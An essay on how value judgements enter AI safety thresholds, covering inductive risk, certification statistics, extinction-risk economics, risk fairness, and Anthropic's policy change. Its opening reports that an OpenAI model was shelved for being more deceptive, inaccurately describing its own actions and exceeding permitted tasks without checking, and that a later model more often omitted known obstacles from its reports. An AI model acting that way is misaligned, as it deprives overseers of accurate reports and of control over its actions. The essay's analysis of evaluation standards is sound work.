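In September 2026, OpenAI stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because of test results. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported the company's confirmation. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes described its own actions inaccurately. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it was permitted to do without checking first. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, adds that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, without naming them.

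These results could decide the matter because OpenAI had a standard to compare them with. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what it had done. Anyone who accepts that bar can reach a verdict from the test results alone. Someone who cares more about finishing difficult work quickly could accept the same results and still want the model released. Jain acknowledged that safety always involves a trade-off.

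In published remarks, Jain does not say what the threshold was or whether OpenAI had written it down before the tests. The timing matters because a company that chooses its threshold after seeing the results can pass or fail any model it likes.

OpenAI's next releases make the standard harder to infer. In October it released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that the model reached Critical, the company's highest level for cyberattack capability, and that OpenAI kept the protections it had built for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI therefore released a model with a Critical capability a month after shelving another for its behaviour.

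Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI also released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. According to OpenAI, as quoted by thezvi, this model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of its behaviour but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Poor reporting was one of OpenAI's two stated reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. Since it released GPT-6.2 Astra anyway, it can't have required a new model to do at least as well as GPT-6 Astra on every measure of honest reporting. It must have judged that the lapse was small enough or that other improvements made up for it. A critic could accept all the test results and still think OpenAI should have shelved this model too.

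### What perfect data would leave

Some of these disagreements would end if somebody paid for more research, because people could accept the results without changing their values. By a standard formula, a trial with about 350 people in each group would have a 90% chance of detecting an effect if language models doubled novices' success rate at the central laboratory tasks, from 6.6% to 13.2%. That trial would be four to five times the size of the Active Site trial. It would be expensive, and researchers would have to repeat it as models improved.

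Other disagreements are also factual, but nobody can collect the data to settle them. We can't observe how many groups would have attempted a biological attack if a company had withheld its system, or confirm a failure rate of one in a billion when we doubt that the tests are independent. Because testing doesn't end these disputes, people can easily mistake them for disputes about values. The people involved may want the same thing but expect different results.

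Suppose that analysts could learn the exact answer to every factual question. They find that a system makes novices 1.4 times as likely to succeed, and they know how many deaths will follow. These figures would not settle whether the system gives novices "meaningful" help, the test for OpenAI's High level in biology, because, as Hong and colleagues note, there is no consensus on how much help counts as meaningful. Perfect data would also let everyone calculate the threshold B/L without error, but people who reject that rule would still reject the result.

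Even so, better evidence can make such a disagreement irrelevant to a particular release. In the earlier example, a system with an estimated risk of 5 in 100,000 a year failed a limit of 1 in 100,000 but passed one of 20 in 100,000. If better tests lower the estimate to 0.5 in 100,000, supporters of both limits will accept the release. If the tests raise it to 50 in 100,000, both groups will oppose it.

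## Can test results be reported without judging which errors are worse?

A laboratory that tests an AI system might report, "This system cannot guide a novice through making a pathogen." No set of tests makes that certain, so the laboratory must have decided that it had enough evidence to say so. If the report is wrong, people may die. The opposite error, calling a harmless system dangerous, may lead the developer to withhold something useful.

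The philosopher Carl Hempel called the chance of such a mistake inductive risk. Since the late 1940s, philosophers of science have argued about whether scientists must weigh this risk in moral terms. If they must, the factual premises behind a safety threshold depend partly on value premises.

### Drugs and belt buckles

The best-known argument that scientists must judge which errors are worse comes from Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist has to decide when it is strong enough to accept one, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. She would need to be more certain that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

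Other writers had argued that science involves value judgments because scientists choose which problems to study and have prejudices. Rudner thought these arguments were weak, because a critic can reply that choosing a problem comes before science and that prejudice is a failure to do it properly. Neither reply applies to accepting a hypothesis, which is part of doing science properly. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project physicists had wanted to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in those terms.

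### What the two errors cost

For a yes-or-no threshold, we can turn Rudner's point into a formula. Let P be the probability that a system has crossed the threshold, c<sub>1</sub> the cost of a false alarm, and c<sub>2</sub> the cost of a miss. If we treat the system as over the threshold, we pay c<sub>1</sub> when we are wrong, which costs (1 − P)c<sub>1</sub> on average. If we treat it as under the threshold, the average cost is Pc<sub>2</sub>. To keep the average cost as low as possible, we should treat the threshold as crossed whenever

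Pc<sub>2</sub> > (1 − P)c<sub>1</sub>,

which is the same as

P > c<sub>1</sub>/(c<sub>1</sub> + c<sub>2</sub>).

The probability cutoff is 50% if the two errors are equally bad, 10% if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

Evidence can help us estimate P and part of the costs, such as how many people an attack would kill. It does not determine how we should weigh those deaths against the deaths of patients who would have lived if the system had been available. The formula also assumes that we should minimise the average cost, and someone who thinks averages are a poor guide to disasters may want a lower cutoff.

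Two experts who both put P at 3% can therefore disagree about whether to treat a system as dangerous if one uses a cutoff of 1% and the other 10%. If they publish only their verdicts, readers will think they disagree about what the system can do.

### A vaccine for children or monkeys

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argued that scientists should only report the probability P and let other people decide what to do about it. He imagined a batch of polio vaccine that a laboratory has tested for live virus. A doctor wants to give it to children, and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. If the laboratory accepts that the batch is safe on evidence good enough for monkeys, it may endanger the children. If it insists on evidence good enough for children, the vet may have to do without a vaccine she had good reason to use. If the laboratory instead reports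 the probability that the batch is safe, the doctor and the vet can each compare it with their own cutoff.

The same applies to tests of AI systems. A developer deciding whether to release a system, a hospital deciding whether to buy it and a government preparing for misuse face different consequences if they are wrong, so they could all use the same probability but not the same verdict.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that a scientist who determines that the probability is 3% has accepted another hypothesis, namely that the probability is 3%. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either. He seems right that being 70% confident of rain is different from accepting a theory about one's own confidence. But a laboratory has to publish some figure, and people will rely on it. If the calculation might be wrong, the laboratory must decide how carefully to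 check it first, and it makes sense to check more carefully when lives depend on the result.

Jeffrey admitted that his proposal also needs a satisfactory account of how evidence determines probabilities. Suppose a filter is either good, failing in 0.1% of tries, or bad, failing in 2%, and that it doesn't fail in 300 tests. A good filter has a 74% chance of such a record, and a bad one about 0.2%. An analyst who initially thought the two equally likely should now think there is about a 0.3% chance that the filter is bad. For an analyst who was initially 90% sure it was bad, that chance is now about 2.8%. If the filter is acceptable only when the chance that it is bad is below 1%, the first analyst will accept it and the second will reject it, even though both saw the same tests.

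These analysts disagree about facts, not values, but a laboratory may still have no single probability to report. It could instead publish the chance of the test results under each hypothesis, 74% and 0.2%, and let readers combine these figures with their own starting views.

### Accepting a claim without acting on it

The philosopher Isaac Levi rejected both positions. In *Must the scientist make value judgements?* (1984), first published in 1960, he argued that scientists can accept hypotheses without letting their own preferences affect the choice.

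Audi (1982) explains in *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance* that Levi's main objection to Rudner was that a person can accept a hypothesis without choosing to act on it for any particular purpose. A scientist needs a minimum probability for acceptance, but she can take it from shared rules of scientific inference. Once she has committed to those rules, she needs no further value judgements. Levi left open whether the rules would give every scientist the same minimum.

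Audi applies this distinction to Rudner's drug. A scientist might accept that the drug isn't toxic but still think it unreasonable to put it into general use, because she considers the evidence only just good enough for acceptance.

Levi's reply works well for research with no immediate use. An astronomer estimating the age of a distant star does not need to ask who would suffer if she were wrong. The reply is less helpful for safety thresholds, because under a rule such as "If the system has this capability, do not release it", the release decision depends on whether somebody accepts that the system has the capability.

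A company could separate accepting that a system is dangerous from acting on the risk. Its scientists might decline to accept that the system is dangerous, while its managers add safeguards because even a 5% chance of danger worries them. But then the managers are using the probability and don't need the scientists' verdict. If the managers do rely on the verdict, they may adopt a standard of proof that is wrong for their purpose. Suppose the scientists accept a hypothesis only when its probability exceeds 95%. By the formula, a company that waits for their verdict before treating a system as dangerous acts as if a false alarm were 19 times as bad as a miss, which few people who worry about biological attacks believe.

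### Seven pathologists and a majority vote

Jeffrey and Levi discuss the moment when a scientist has her evidence and must decide what to conclude. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that scientists already take inductive risks when they choose their methods, classify their data and interpret their results.

Her main example is research on dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. In 1978 Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study in which they gave dioxin to rats for two years and then looked for tumours. Regulators relied heavily on the results for female rats' livers. Pathologists have examined the same liver slides at least three times, for the original study, for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and at the request of the paper industry in 1990, and they counted different numbers of tumours each time. The seven pathologists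 in the 1990 review had a new classification system meant to make such judgements clearer, but they still disagreed and decided by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after the review.

A pathologist who counts every borderline growth as cancer will protect the public but may impose unnecessary costs on industry, while one who counts none will do the opposite. Blinding the pathologists usually reduces this problem, because any tendency to overcount or undercount tumours then affects all the groups alike. Blinding did not fully work here, because the higher doses had visibly damaged the livers and the pathologists could recognise the high-dose samples.

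People who grade AI systems' answers face similar choices. Suppose graders read 1,000 answers to dangerous requests and find 10 that clearly help an attacker and 15 that are borderline. The failure rate is 2.5% if they count the borderline answers as failures and 1.0% if they don't, so the system meets a 2% limit only under the second count. Any probability of harm calculated from one of these rates also depends on the graders' choice, and a manager who sees only that probability can't correct for it.

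Douglas therefore shows that Jeffrey's proposal isn't enough to keep moral judgements out of science. The graders would still apply a value judgement, whether or not they thought about it, if they ignored the consequences and counted an answer as harmful whenever that seemed more likely than not. A defender of neutral science might recommend this rule, but it sets a cutoff of 50%, which by the formula is the best policy only if the two errors are equally bad.

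### Hedging the findings

The graders could also leave the 15 borderline answers undecided and report that the failure rate is between 1.0% and 2.5%. *In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz 2013) recommends this kind of report. Betz agrees that scientists who must give definite answers under uncertainty have to decide which errors to risk, but he denies that they must give definite answers. They can instead report ranges, run the analysis with several models, or make their findings conditional on an assumption. His example of good practice is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments. Betz thinks neutrality matters because in a democracy, legitimate institutions rather than a handful of experts should choose collective goals.

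His proposal improves on Jeffrey's because it does not require scientists to express all their uncertainty as probabilities. If two analysts start with different views of a filter, a laboratory can report both results and explain the difference.

In a later book that Betz quotes, Douglas objects that a statement about uncertainty can also be mistaken. The true failure rate might lie outside the reported range, and a scientist who decides that this possibility is too small to mention has judged that the consequences of being wrong don't matter much. Betz proposes weakening the claim until the evidence fully supports it. This answers Douglas in some cases, because nobody has a serious reason to doubt a statement like "Three graders marked 10 answers as harmful and disagreed about 15."

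The more scientists hedge, the less informative their results become. Saying that a failure rate is between 0% and 100% is true but useless. Advisers have to stop hedging at some point, and where they should stop depends partly on what their readers need to decide and what would happen if the advice were wrong. Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that practical limits on how science advisers communicate their results make value judgements unavoidable. For example, an official form may offer only "low risk", "medium risk" and "high risk". An adviser whose estimate lies near a boundary must tick one and so decide which mistake she would rather risk making.

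Betz is right that a laboratory can leave most of the weighing of errors to its readers, and a report that gives the range and the raw counts is better than one that gives only a verdict. But the developer has to weigh the errors itself, because it must either release the system or hold it back, and the range of 1.0% to 2.5% falls on both sides of its 2% limit.

### Three hundred clean tests

The problem also arises when every test has a clear result. After n tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n at 95% confidence and about 4.6/n at 99% confidence. For 300 such tests, the bounds are 1.0% and 1.5%.

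If a regulator has set a limit of 1.2%, the system meets it at 95% confidence but not at 99%, based on the same 300 tests. The highest confidence level at which the system would meet the limit is about 97.3%, and the test results don't show whether a regulator should require a higher one.

The choice of confidence level affects both kinds of error. Suppose that the regulator plans the tests in advance and approves a system only if it never fails:

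| Confidence level | Tests needed for a limit of 1.2% | Chance of approving a system that fails 1.2% of the time | Chance of rejecting a system that fails 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 249 | 5% | 22% |
| 99% | 382 | 1% | 32% |

At the higher level, the regulator approves fewer bad systems but rejects more good ones. It could reduce both errors by running thousands of tests and allowing a few failures, but this would cost more, and it would still have to choose a balance between them. Rudner quotes a statistics textbook that says the usual levels have become customary "without any rigid theoretical justification".

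A laboratory can avoid choosing a confidence level by publishing the bounds at several levels. But a regulator's rule of "no more than 1.2%" is incomplete unless it also states how sure the regulator must be that the limit is met.

### Certification in two stages

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose separating the value judgements from the engineering. In the first stage, a public authority decides how often a system may fail and in what range of conditions it has to work. They compare this with setting a speed limit, which involves accepting some road deaths, and they say that engineering alone cannot determine either choice. In the second stage, engineers test the system, which receives a certificate only if the upper bound on its failure rate is no higher than the permitted rate.

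The tests use two existing statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA. To test a network that recognises pedestrians, RoMA makes many slightly altered copies of a picture, for example with added glare. For each copy, it records the network's confidence in the most likely wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell-shaped curve), RoMA uses the curve to calculate how often such a change would cause a mistake. gRoMA repeats this for many pictures, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

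Levy and Perl's proposal would be a clear improvement on letting a company pick its own limit after seeing the results. Anyone could check the certificate by repeating the tests, and people who think the limit is too high would know whom to argue with. But the second stage still involves several decisions about which errors to risk.

One remaining choice is the confidence level, which the authority does not fix. Levy and Perl use 99% in an illustration and note that there is always some chance of certifying a bad system. If the engineers can choose the level, they can decide whether a system that has completed 300 tests without a failure passes.

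The engineers also have to decide what to do when the scores do not follow a normal curve. The curve lets them estimate failures too rare to appear in their sample, but only if it correctly describes the most extreme scores, which they have seen least often. Scores often fail the check for normality when the text people give to language models contains small typing errors. In that case, Levy and Perl say the engineers can either examine every possible input, which is usually impossible, or narrow the range of conditions until the scores pass. Narrowing the range changes something that the authority was supposed to decide, though Levy and Perl require the engineers to flag whatever they leave out.

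The check may also be stricter than necessary. In one comparison, RoMA's estimates for typing errors were within 0.17 percentage points of the true values even though the scores were not normally distributed. Levy and Perl would still refuse a formal certificate in such cases. That may be wise, but it rests on a judgement that certifying a bad system without a guarantee is worse than risking the rejection of a good one.

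Somebody also has to decide when the engineers have searched enough for flaws. Levy and Perl acknowledge that random samples can miss a narrow but catastrophic flaw, and that the system would then be wrongly certified. More searching would reduce this danger.

Some technical choices can be made without judging which errors are worse. gRoMA calculates its margin with Hoeffding's inequality, a formula that works for many kinds of data but tends to overestimate the risk. For 300 pass-or-fail tests with no failures, it gives an upper bound of 7.1% at 95% confidence, when a bound of 1.0% is also valid. For tests this simple, the lower bound offers the same protection and more information, so engineers can prefer it without making a value judgement. The choice of formula has large practical effects. Levy and Perl suggest using Hoeffding's inequality to calculate how many samples a developer needs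 to certify a limit of one failure in a billion at 99% confidence, which comes to at least 2.3 billion billion. Their example, an emergency braking system for cars, is a proof of concept, and they leave trials on a deployed system to later work.

### Fixing the choices in advance

The authority could make most of these decisions itself. Besides the limit and the range of conditions, it could set the confidence level, the sampling plan, the formula and the procedure for scores that are not normally distributed. Two laboratories with very different moral views would then reach the same verdict from the same data. This resembles Levi's idea that scientists who have committed to shared rules need no further value judgements, except that here the rules come from a regulator.

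Fixing the choices in advance prevents engineers from deciding a case by their own values, or by their employer's. It does not refute Rudner, because somebody still has to judge which errors are worse. Levy and Perl can accept that, since their aim is to have people make these judgements in public before the tests begin. (Which people should make them is a political question.)

No one can settle every choice beforehand. The pathologists who disagreed about rat livers were already using a classification that experts had revised to prevent such disagreements. Graders of AI systems will also meet answers that nobody foresaw when writing the instructions. A sensible plan would have them report the results under each reading and refer the choice back to the authority. A confidence level suited to one use may also be wrong for another, as in Jeffrey's vaccine example. If an authority requires 99%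 confidence for every system, instead of setting different levels for different uses, it will be too strict with some and too lenient with others.

### "Cannot rule out"

In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its Astra model had a critical cyber capability, though it had not yet concluded that the model had one. The company tightened its controls while testing continued, rather than treating Astra as an ordinary model until it had proof. That choice about the burden of proof makes sense if missing a critical capability would be much worse than a false alarm.

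But almost any capable model would meet the "cannot rule out" standard if it were taken literally. Three hundred clean tests do not rule out a failure rate of 0.5%, and no number of tests would rule out every possible route to an attack. The literal standard resembles the minimax criterion, a rule from statistics for choosing the option with the least bad worst case. If a miss is worse than a false alarm, and testing can never fully exclude a miss, a company that follows this rule will treat every system as dangerous whatever the test results. Jeffrey thought the criterion too pessimistic as a general policy, though he granted that extreme caution is sometimes wise. A company that wants test results to matter needs to set a probability below which it will count a capability as ruled out, because the phrase "cannot rule out" does not specify one.

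A company also doesn't need the same cutoff for every decision. Suppose that a miss would do 99 units of harm, a few weeks of unnecessary stricter controls would do 1 unit, and cancelling the model unnecessarily would do 11. The cutoff is 1% for the controls and 10% for cancelling. At a probability of 3%, the company should tighten its controls and keep the model, at least until it knows more.

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, so its caution was not a false alarm. But one correct alarm is little evidence that the standard was right, because a company that raised an alarm about every model would also have been correct about Astra.

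OpenAI then had to decide how much evidence to require that its safeguards worked, and it judged them good enough for release. A cautious company has to require strong evidence at this step, because if it only asked whether the safeguards might work, any plausible safeguard would pass. Suppose a company tightens its controls because there is a 3% chance that a model is dangerous, and further tests then confirm the danger. If the company releases the model when it is only 90% sure that the safeguards are adequate, it accepts a 10% chance of releasing a dangerous model without adequate protection.

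## What happens when people disagree about the ends?

Suppose everyone knows all the relevant facts about releasing the system in the earlier example: it would prevent 200 deaths a year, it would add exactly 5 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of a disaster, and that disaster would kill 1,000,000 people. Because the risk is known, nobody has to ask which errors would be worse.

One manager counts every death equally. By the rule p* = B/L, she accepts any risk below 20 in 100,000, so she wants to release the system. Her colleague thinks that a death in a disaster of this size is ten times as bad as a death from an ordinary illness. If we call this disaster weight w, the threshold becomes

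p* = B/(wL).

With w = 10, p* is 200 divided by 10,000,000, or 2 in 100,000. The system now fails, although no fact about it has changed.

The verdict changes at a weight of 4. The release causes pL = 50 expected deaths a year, so the benefits outweigh the harm as long as 50w is less than 200. Someone with a weight of 3 should release the system, and someone with a weight of 5 should withhold it. The figure of 4 comes entirely from the evidence, but no further study of the system would show whether a person's weight ought to be above or below 4.

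The disaster weight is a contested end, meaning an end, or a weighting of ends, on which informed people disagree even when they agree on the facts. Under Laudan's analysis, her rule is "If you want the fewest deaths, counting them all equally, release the system," and his is "If you want the fewest deaths, counting those in a disaster tenfold, withhold it." Both means-end claims are true, so evidence can't favour one rule over the other, but the company can't follow both.

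### One disaster or many separate deaths

Part of the colleague's weight may come from a factual belief rather than a value judgment. A million deaths within a few weeks would overwhelm hospitals and disrupt food supplies, and many people who never caught the disease would die. If these indirect deaths doubled the toll, L would be 2,000,000 and the threshold would fall to 10 in 100,000 without any weight. Analysts can estimate indirect deaths, at least roughly. If the colleague wants a weight of 10 only because of indirect deaths, he should drop the weight once L includes them, or he will count them twice.

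He might instead think that a disaster is worse than the same number of separate deaths. Human extinction is the extreme case. *The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2023 working paper by the economist Charles Jones, treats the certain death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction, because each person faces a 10% chance of dying either way. Jones acknowledges that many people disagree, and that their view could justify more cautious limits. If 10% of people die, the rest can rebuild, but extinction leaves nobody to do so.

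We could object that the colleague would let 200 people die each year to avoid an average of 50 deaths. The 200 might ask why their lives count for a tenth as much as other people's. He could answer that a disaster also destroys something that belongs to nobody in particular, such as a functioning society, and that he values that as well as lives. Both positions are consistent, and neither depends on a mistake about what the system does.

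He also has to decide how the weight changes with the size of the disaster. If it jumped from 1 to 10 at a million deaths, the millionth death would make a disaster about ten times as bad. He could avoid this by treating N deaths in a single event as equivalent to N<sup>a</sup> separate deaths, where the exponent a is slightly above 1. An exponent of 7/6 gives each death a weight of 10 in a disaster that kills a million people, about 3 in one that kills a thousand, and about 32 in one that kills a billion. An exponent of 1 gives every death equal weight, as the first manager does.

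### Growth and the risk of extinction

Jones built his model to ask how much risk of extinction a society should accept in exchange for faster economic growth. In its simplest version, using advanced AI raises consumption per person at a yearly rate g but carries a yearly risk of extinction at a rate δ. The society chooses how many years, T, to use it. After T years, consumption has grown by a factor of e<sup>gT</sup>, and the chance that humanity is still alive is e<sup>−δT</sup>.

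The choice depends on how much people gain from becoming richer. Economists measure this with a utility function, which assigns a number to how well off a person is at each level of consumption. Jones uses a standard family of these functions, with a parameter γ (gamma) that determines how quickly extra consumption loses its value:

- When γ is 1, utility is logarithmic. Each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, so there is no limit to how well off a person can become.
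- When γ is 2, each doubling adds only half as much utility as the one before. Utility therefore has a ceiling that no amount of consumption can exceed.

Let v be the value of a year of life, expressed as a multiple of a year's consumption. Jones puts v at about 6 for the average American today, because a year of life is typically valued at around $250,000 and yearly consumption per person is around $40,000. Using the AI a little longer brings growth worth g but risks losing lives at a cost of δv. The society should therefore continue as long as δv is less than g, and stop when

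v = g/δ.

As people become richer, v rises, because they have more to lose by dying and gain less from further wealth. With g at 10% a year and δ at 1%, the society should stop when v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on γ:

| γ | Years of using the AI | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

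People who choose different rows of this table can agree about how fast the economy would grow, how dangerous the AI is and how much a year of life is worth today. They disagree only about how much better it would be to live at a far higher level of consumption, and yet the total risk they accept ranges from 2% to 33%. (Jones describes his yearly risks as "completely made up", so the percentages are illustrations rather than proposed limits.)

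In a second version of the model, society faces a single risk of extinction when it adopts the AI, and Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking. He assumes that without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. If AI raises growth to 10%, the highest acceptable risk is 35% when γ is close to 1, 4.9% when it is 2 and 1.9% when it is 3. Even if AI made consumption infinite immediately, the highest acceptable risk would rise only to 7.1% when γ is 2 and 2.6% when it is 3, because utility has a ceiling.

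With γ at 1 or below, a society should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. Jones calls this result unappealing and notes that much of the economic literature assumes a γ above 1. His reaction seems reasonable, but it is a judgement about what a society should risk, not a measurement. Economists can estimate γ from how people behave with their own money, but using that estimate here assumes that a society should gamble with everyone's lives the way individuals gamble with their incomes.

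Some of the facts matter even more than γ. If AI also halved the death rate, the highest acceptable risk would rise from 4.9% to 29% when γ is 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% when γ is 3. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does, and Jones points out that they are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction. Two people who disagree about whether γ is 2 or 3 should therefore care a lot about whether AI will lead to such medical advances. If it will, their limits are close together and much higher.

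### People who do not exist yet

People also disagree about how much weight to give future people. Extinction would prevent all of them from living, so giving them more weight can lower the risk of extinction that someone will accept. Jones finds that it does so only if AI does not make people live longer.

He varies the discount rate, which determines how much less a benefit counts for each year that it lies in the future. Lowering it gives future people more weight. In his calculations for infinite consumption with γ at 3, the lower rate has opposite effects depending on what AI does to the death rate:

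| | Highest acceptable risk, original discount rate | Highest acceptable risk, lower discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| AI leaves the death rate at 1% | 2.6% | 0.9% |
| AI halves the death rate to 0.5% | 26.9% | 91.0% |

Jones explains the surprising result in the bottom row with a simple example. Suppose the same number of people are born each year and everyone lives to 100. If AI lets everyone live to 200, each generation has twice as many years of life, which doubles the world's total. A utilitarian who adds up all those years without discounting later ones should accept up to a 50% chance of extinction for that gain.

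A person who cares more about the future than her neighbour does may be either more or less cautious than him, depending on a fact about medicine. Evidence could show which of them should favour the stricter limit, but it would not show which of them gives the future the right weight.

Many people who worry about future generations would also reject the calculation. They might think a long future for humanity matters in itself, and that longer lives in one possible future can't make up for an even chance of no future at all. Others would object for the opposite reason. They think nobody is wronged by never being born, so extinction is terrible mainly because it kills everyone alive.

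The choice between these views can change a threshold greatly. If a disaster would kill all 8 billion people alive, and the system would prevent 200 deaths, p* is 1 in 40 million. If we also count the future people who would never be born, and suppose that this brings the total to 800 billion, p* falls to 1 in 4 billion. The choice matters much less for a disaster that kills a million people but that humanity survives.

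### Who benefits and who bears the risk

The first manager's rule compares total deaths, regardless of who dies. Suppose the world has 8 billion people, a disaster could strike any of them, and the new medicines reach only the 1 billion who live in rich countries. The release raises everyone's annual chance of death by about 1 in 160 million. For people who can get the medicines, it also lowers that chance by 1 in 5 million, which is 32 times as much. The other 7 billion gain nothing, and the release causes about 44 expected deaths among them each year.

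The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks that comparing totals leaves out each person's right not to be exposed to risk. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), he observes that moral theories mostly deal with actions whose outcomes we can know beforehand. We could try to extend them to risky actions by weighting the value of each outcome by its probability, as an expected number of deaths does, but Hansson argues that this fails. He starts instead from the right not to be exposed to risk, which he treats as prima facie, meaning that it holds unless something outweighs it.

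The right not to be exposed to risk must have exceptions, because without them it would rule out driving, which puts pedestrians at some risk. Hansson holds that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Driving can meet this condition, because most people endangered by other people's cars also benefit from having roads. An AI release that exposes 7 billion people to a risk but gives them no medicine does not meet it, at least when considered by itself.

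Now suppose the company makes the medicines available everywhere and they still prevent 200 deaths in total. The medicines reduce each person's chance of dying by 1 in 40 million, four times the added risk. The totals are still 200 deaths prevented and 50 caused, so the first manager sees no improvement. On Hansson's view, the release is now much easier to justify.

Evidence can show who gets the medicines and who would die in a disaster. A developer might argue that people who gain nothing from this release will gain from later ones, and researchers could check that too. But people who agree about all this may still disagree about whether the arrangement is fair, or whether fairness should outweigh the 150 lives the release saves on balance.

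Giving each person a right to protection doesn't always lead to a stricter threshold. A regulator could interpret the right as capping any person's added chance of death at 1 in a million a year. With 8 billion people at equal risk, that cap would permit a 0.8% chance each year of a disaster that kills a million, which is 160 times the risk in the example. Someone especially averse to large disasters would find this far too lax, even though no individual faces much danger.

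Jones's model also implies that if everyone's consumption grows at the same rate, poorer people should accept more risk from AI, because extra consumption is worth more to them. With γ at 2 and a yearly risk of 1%, a person with half the average American's consumption should, by his formula, want to continue for about 11 years, at a total risk of 11%. The average American should stop at a total risk of 4%, and someone who consumes twice the average should take no risk. Their interests differ even though they have the same utility function and the same facts. If the growth goes mostly to people who are already rich, the poor lose their reason to accept the risk.

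### Added to what?

Both managers measured the added risk against a world without this one release, and that choice of baseline was itself a value premise. To see how much depends on it, take a different system and suppose that the yearly chance of a disaster after its release will be 20 in 100,000. The company could report any of the following figures:

| Baseline | Yearly chance without the release | Added risk |
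|---|---|---|
| A world without advanced AI | 10 in 100,000 | 10 in 100,000 |
| A world in which the company has withdrawn all its models | 17 in 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 |
| Today's world, with the company's previous model | 19 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| A world in which a rival releases an equally dangerous system | 20 in 100,000 | None |

If the limit on added risk is 1 in 100,000, the system fails against the first two baselines and passes against the others. All the figures could be correct, and more precise measurement would not show which one the company should compare with the limit.

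When a company always uses its previous model as the baseline, the total risk can grow without anyone breaking the rule. A single release that adds a risk of 5 in 100,000 would exceed the limit. But if the company releases five models over the year, each adding 1 in 100,000 to the risk of the one before, every release passes and the total increase is the same. This can also happen between rivals if each compares its new model with the other's latest.

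A regulator could prevent this by fixing the baseline at a particular year and limiting the total increase since then. OpenAI uses a fixed baseline for biology, comparing its models with the tools of 2021. The regulator would still have to choose the year and divide the allowed increase among companies.

Estimates of marginal risk can also mislead when several companies' systems give attackers the same help. Suppose three companies sell equally capable systems, which together add 6 in 100,000 to the chance of a disaster. If any one company withdrew its system, attackers would use the other two and the risk would stay the same, so each company can truthfully report a marginal risk of zero. But if all three withdrew, the risk would fall by 6 in 100,000. The companies' reports would add up to zero, which would suggest that none of them is responsible for the added risk.

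Even so, there is a good case for using marginal risk. If attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, a company that withholds its system protects nobody, and the 200 people its medicines would have saved die. Anyone who judges actions by their results should want to know what difference a release makes, and the total risk does not show this. A company that looked only at the total might withhold a harmless product because its competitors were reckless.

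Part of the disagreement disappears once we specify who is deciding. A company cannot remove its rivals' systems from the market, so it cannot choose a world without them. A government can restrict all the companies at once, so it has good reason to compare the present total risk with the risk in that world. Some disagreement remains, because a person may believe that a company should not take part in endangering millions of people even when its withdrawal would change nothing, much as she might refuse to join a theft that would happen without her. She can accept every estimate of marginal risk and still think that marginal risk is the wrong basis for the decision.

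### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic changed its policy partly because of this issue. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original 2023 policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks below acceptable levels. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a summary by the research organisation GovAI, explains that the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The new version dropped that commitment, though GovAI notes that Anthropic did not weaken any of its existing protections.

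Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives the company's main reason. Anthropic argues that what matters to society is the overall risk of a catastrophe, which depends on what all developers do. If one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace of development. The paused developer would also lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic admitted that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

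In its announcement of the change, Anthropic gave other reasons as well:

- Its capability thresholds had turned out to be more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high either.
- It had hoped that models reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. Its own uncertainty weakened that case, and American politics had moved towards competitiveness and growth.
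- Some protections for more capable models might be impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic cited a RAND report that described the highest standard of security against theft as "currently not possible".

Anthropic could have kept the pledge and defined the later requirements to be easy to meet. It said this would have undermined the policy's purpose, and it deserves some credit for changing the pledge openly instead.

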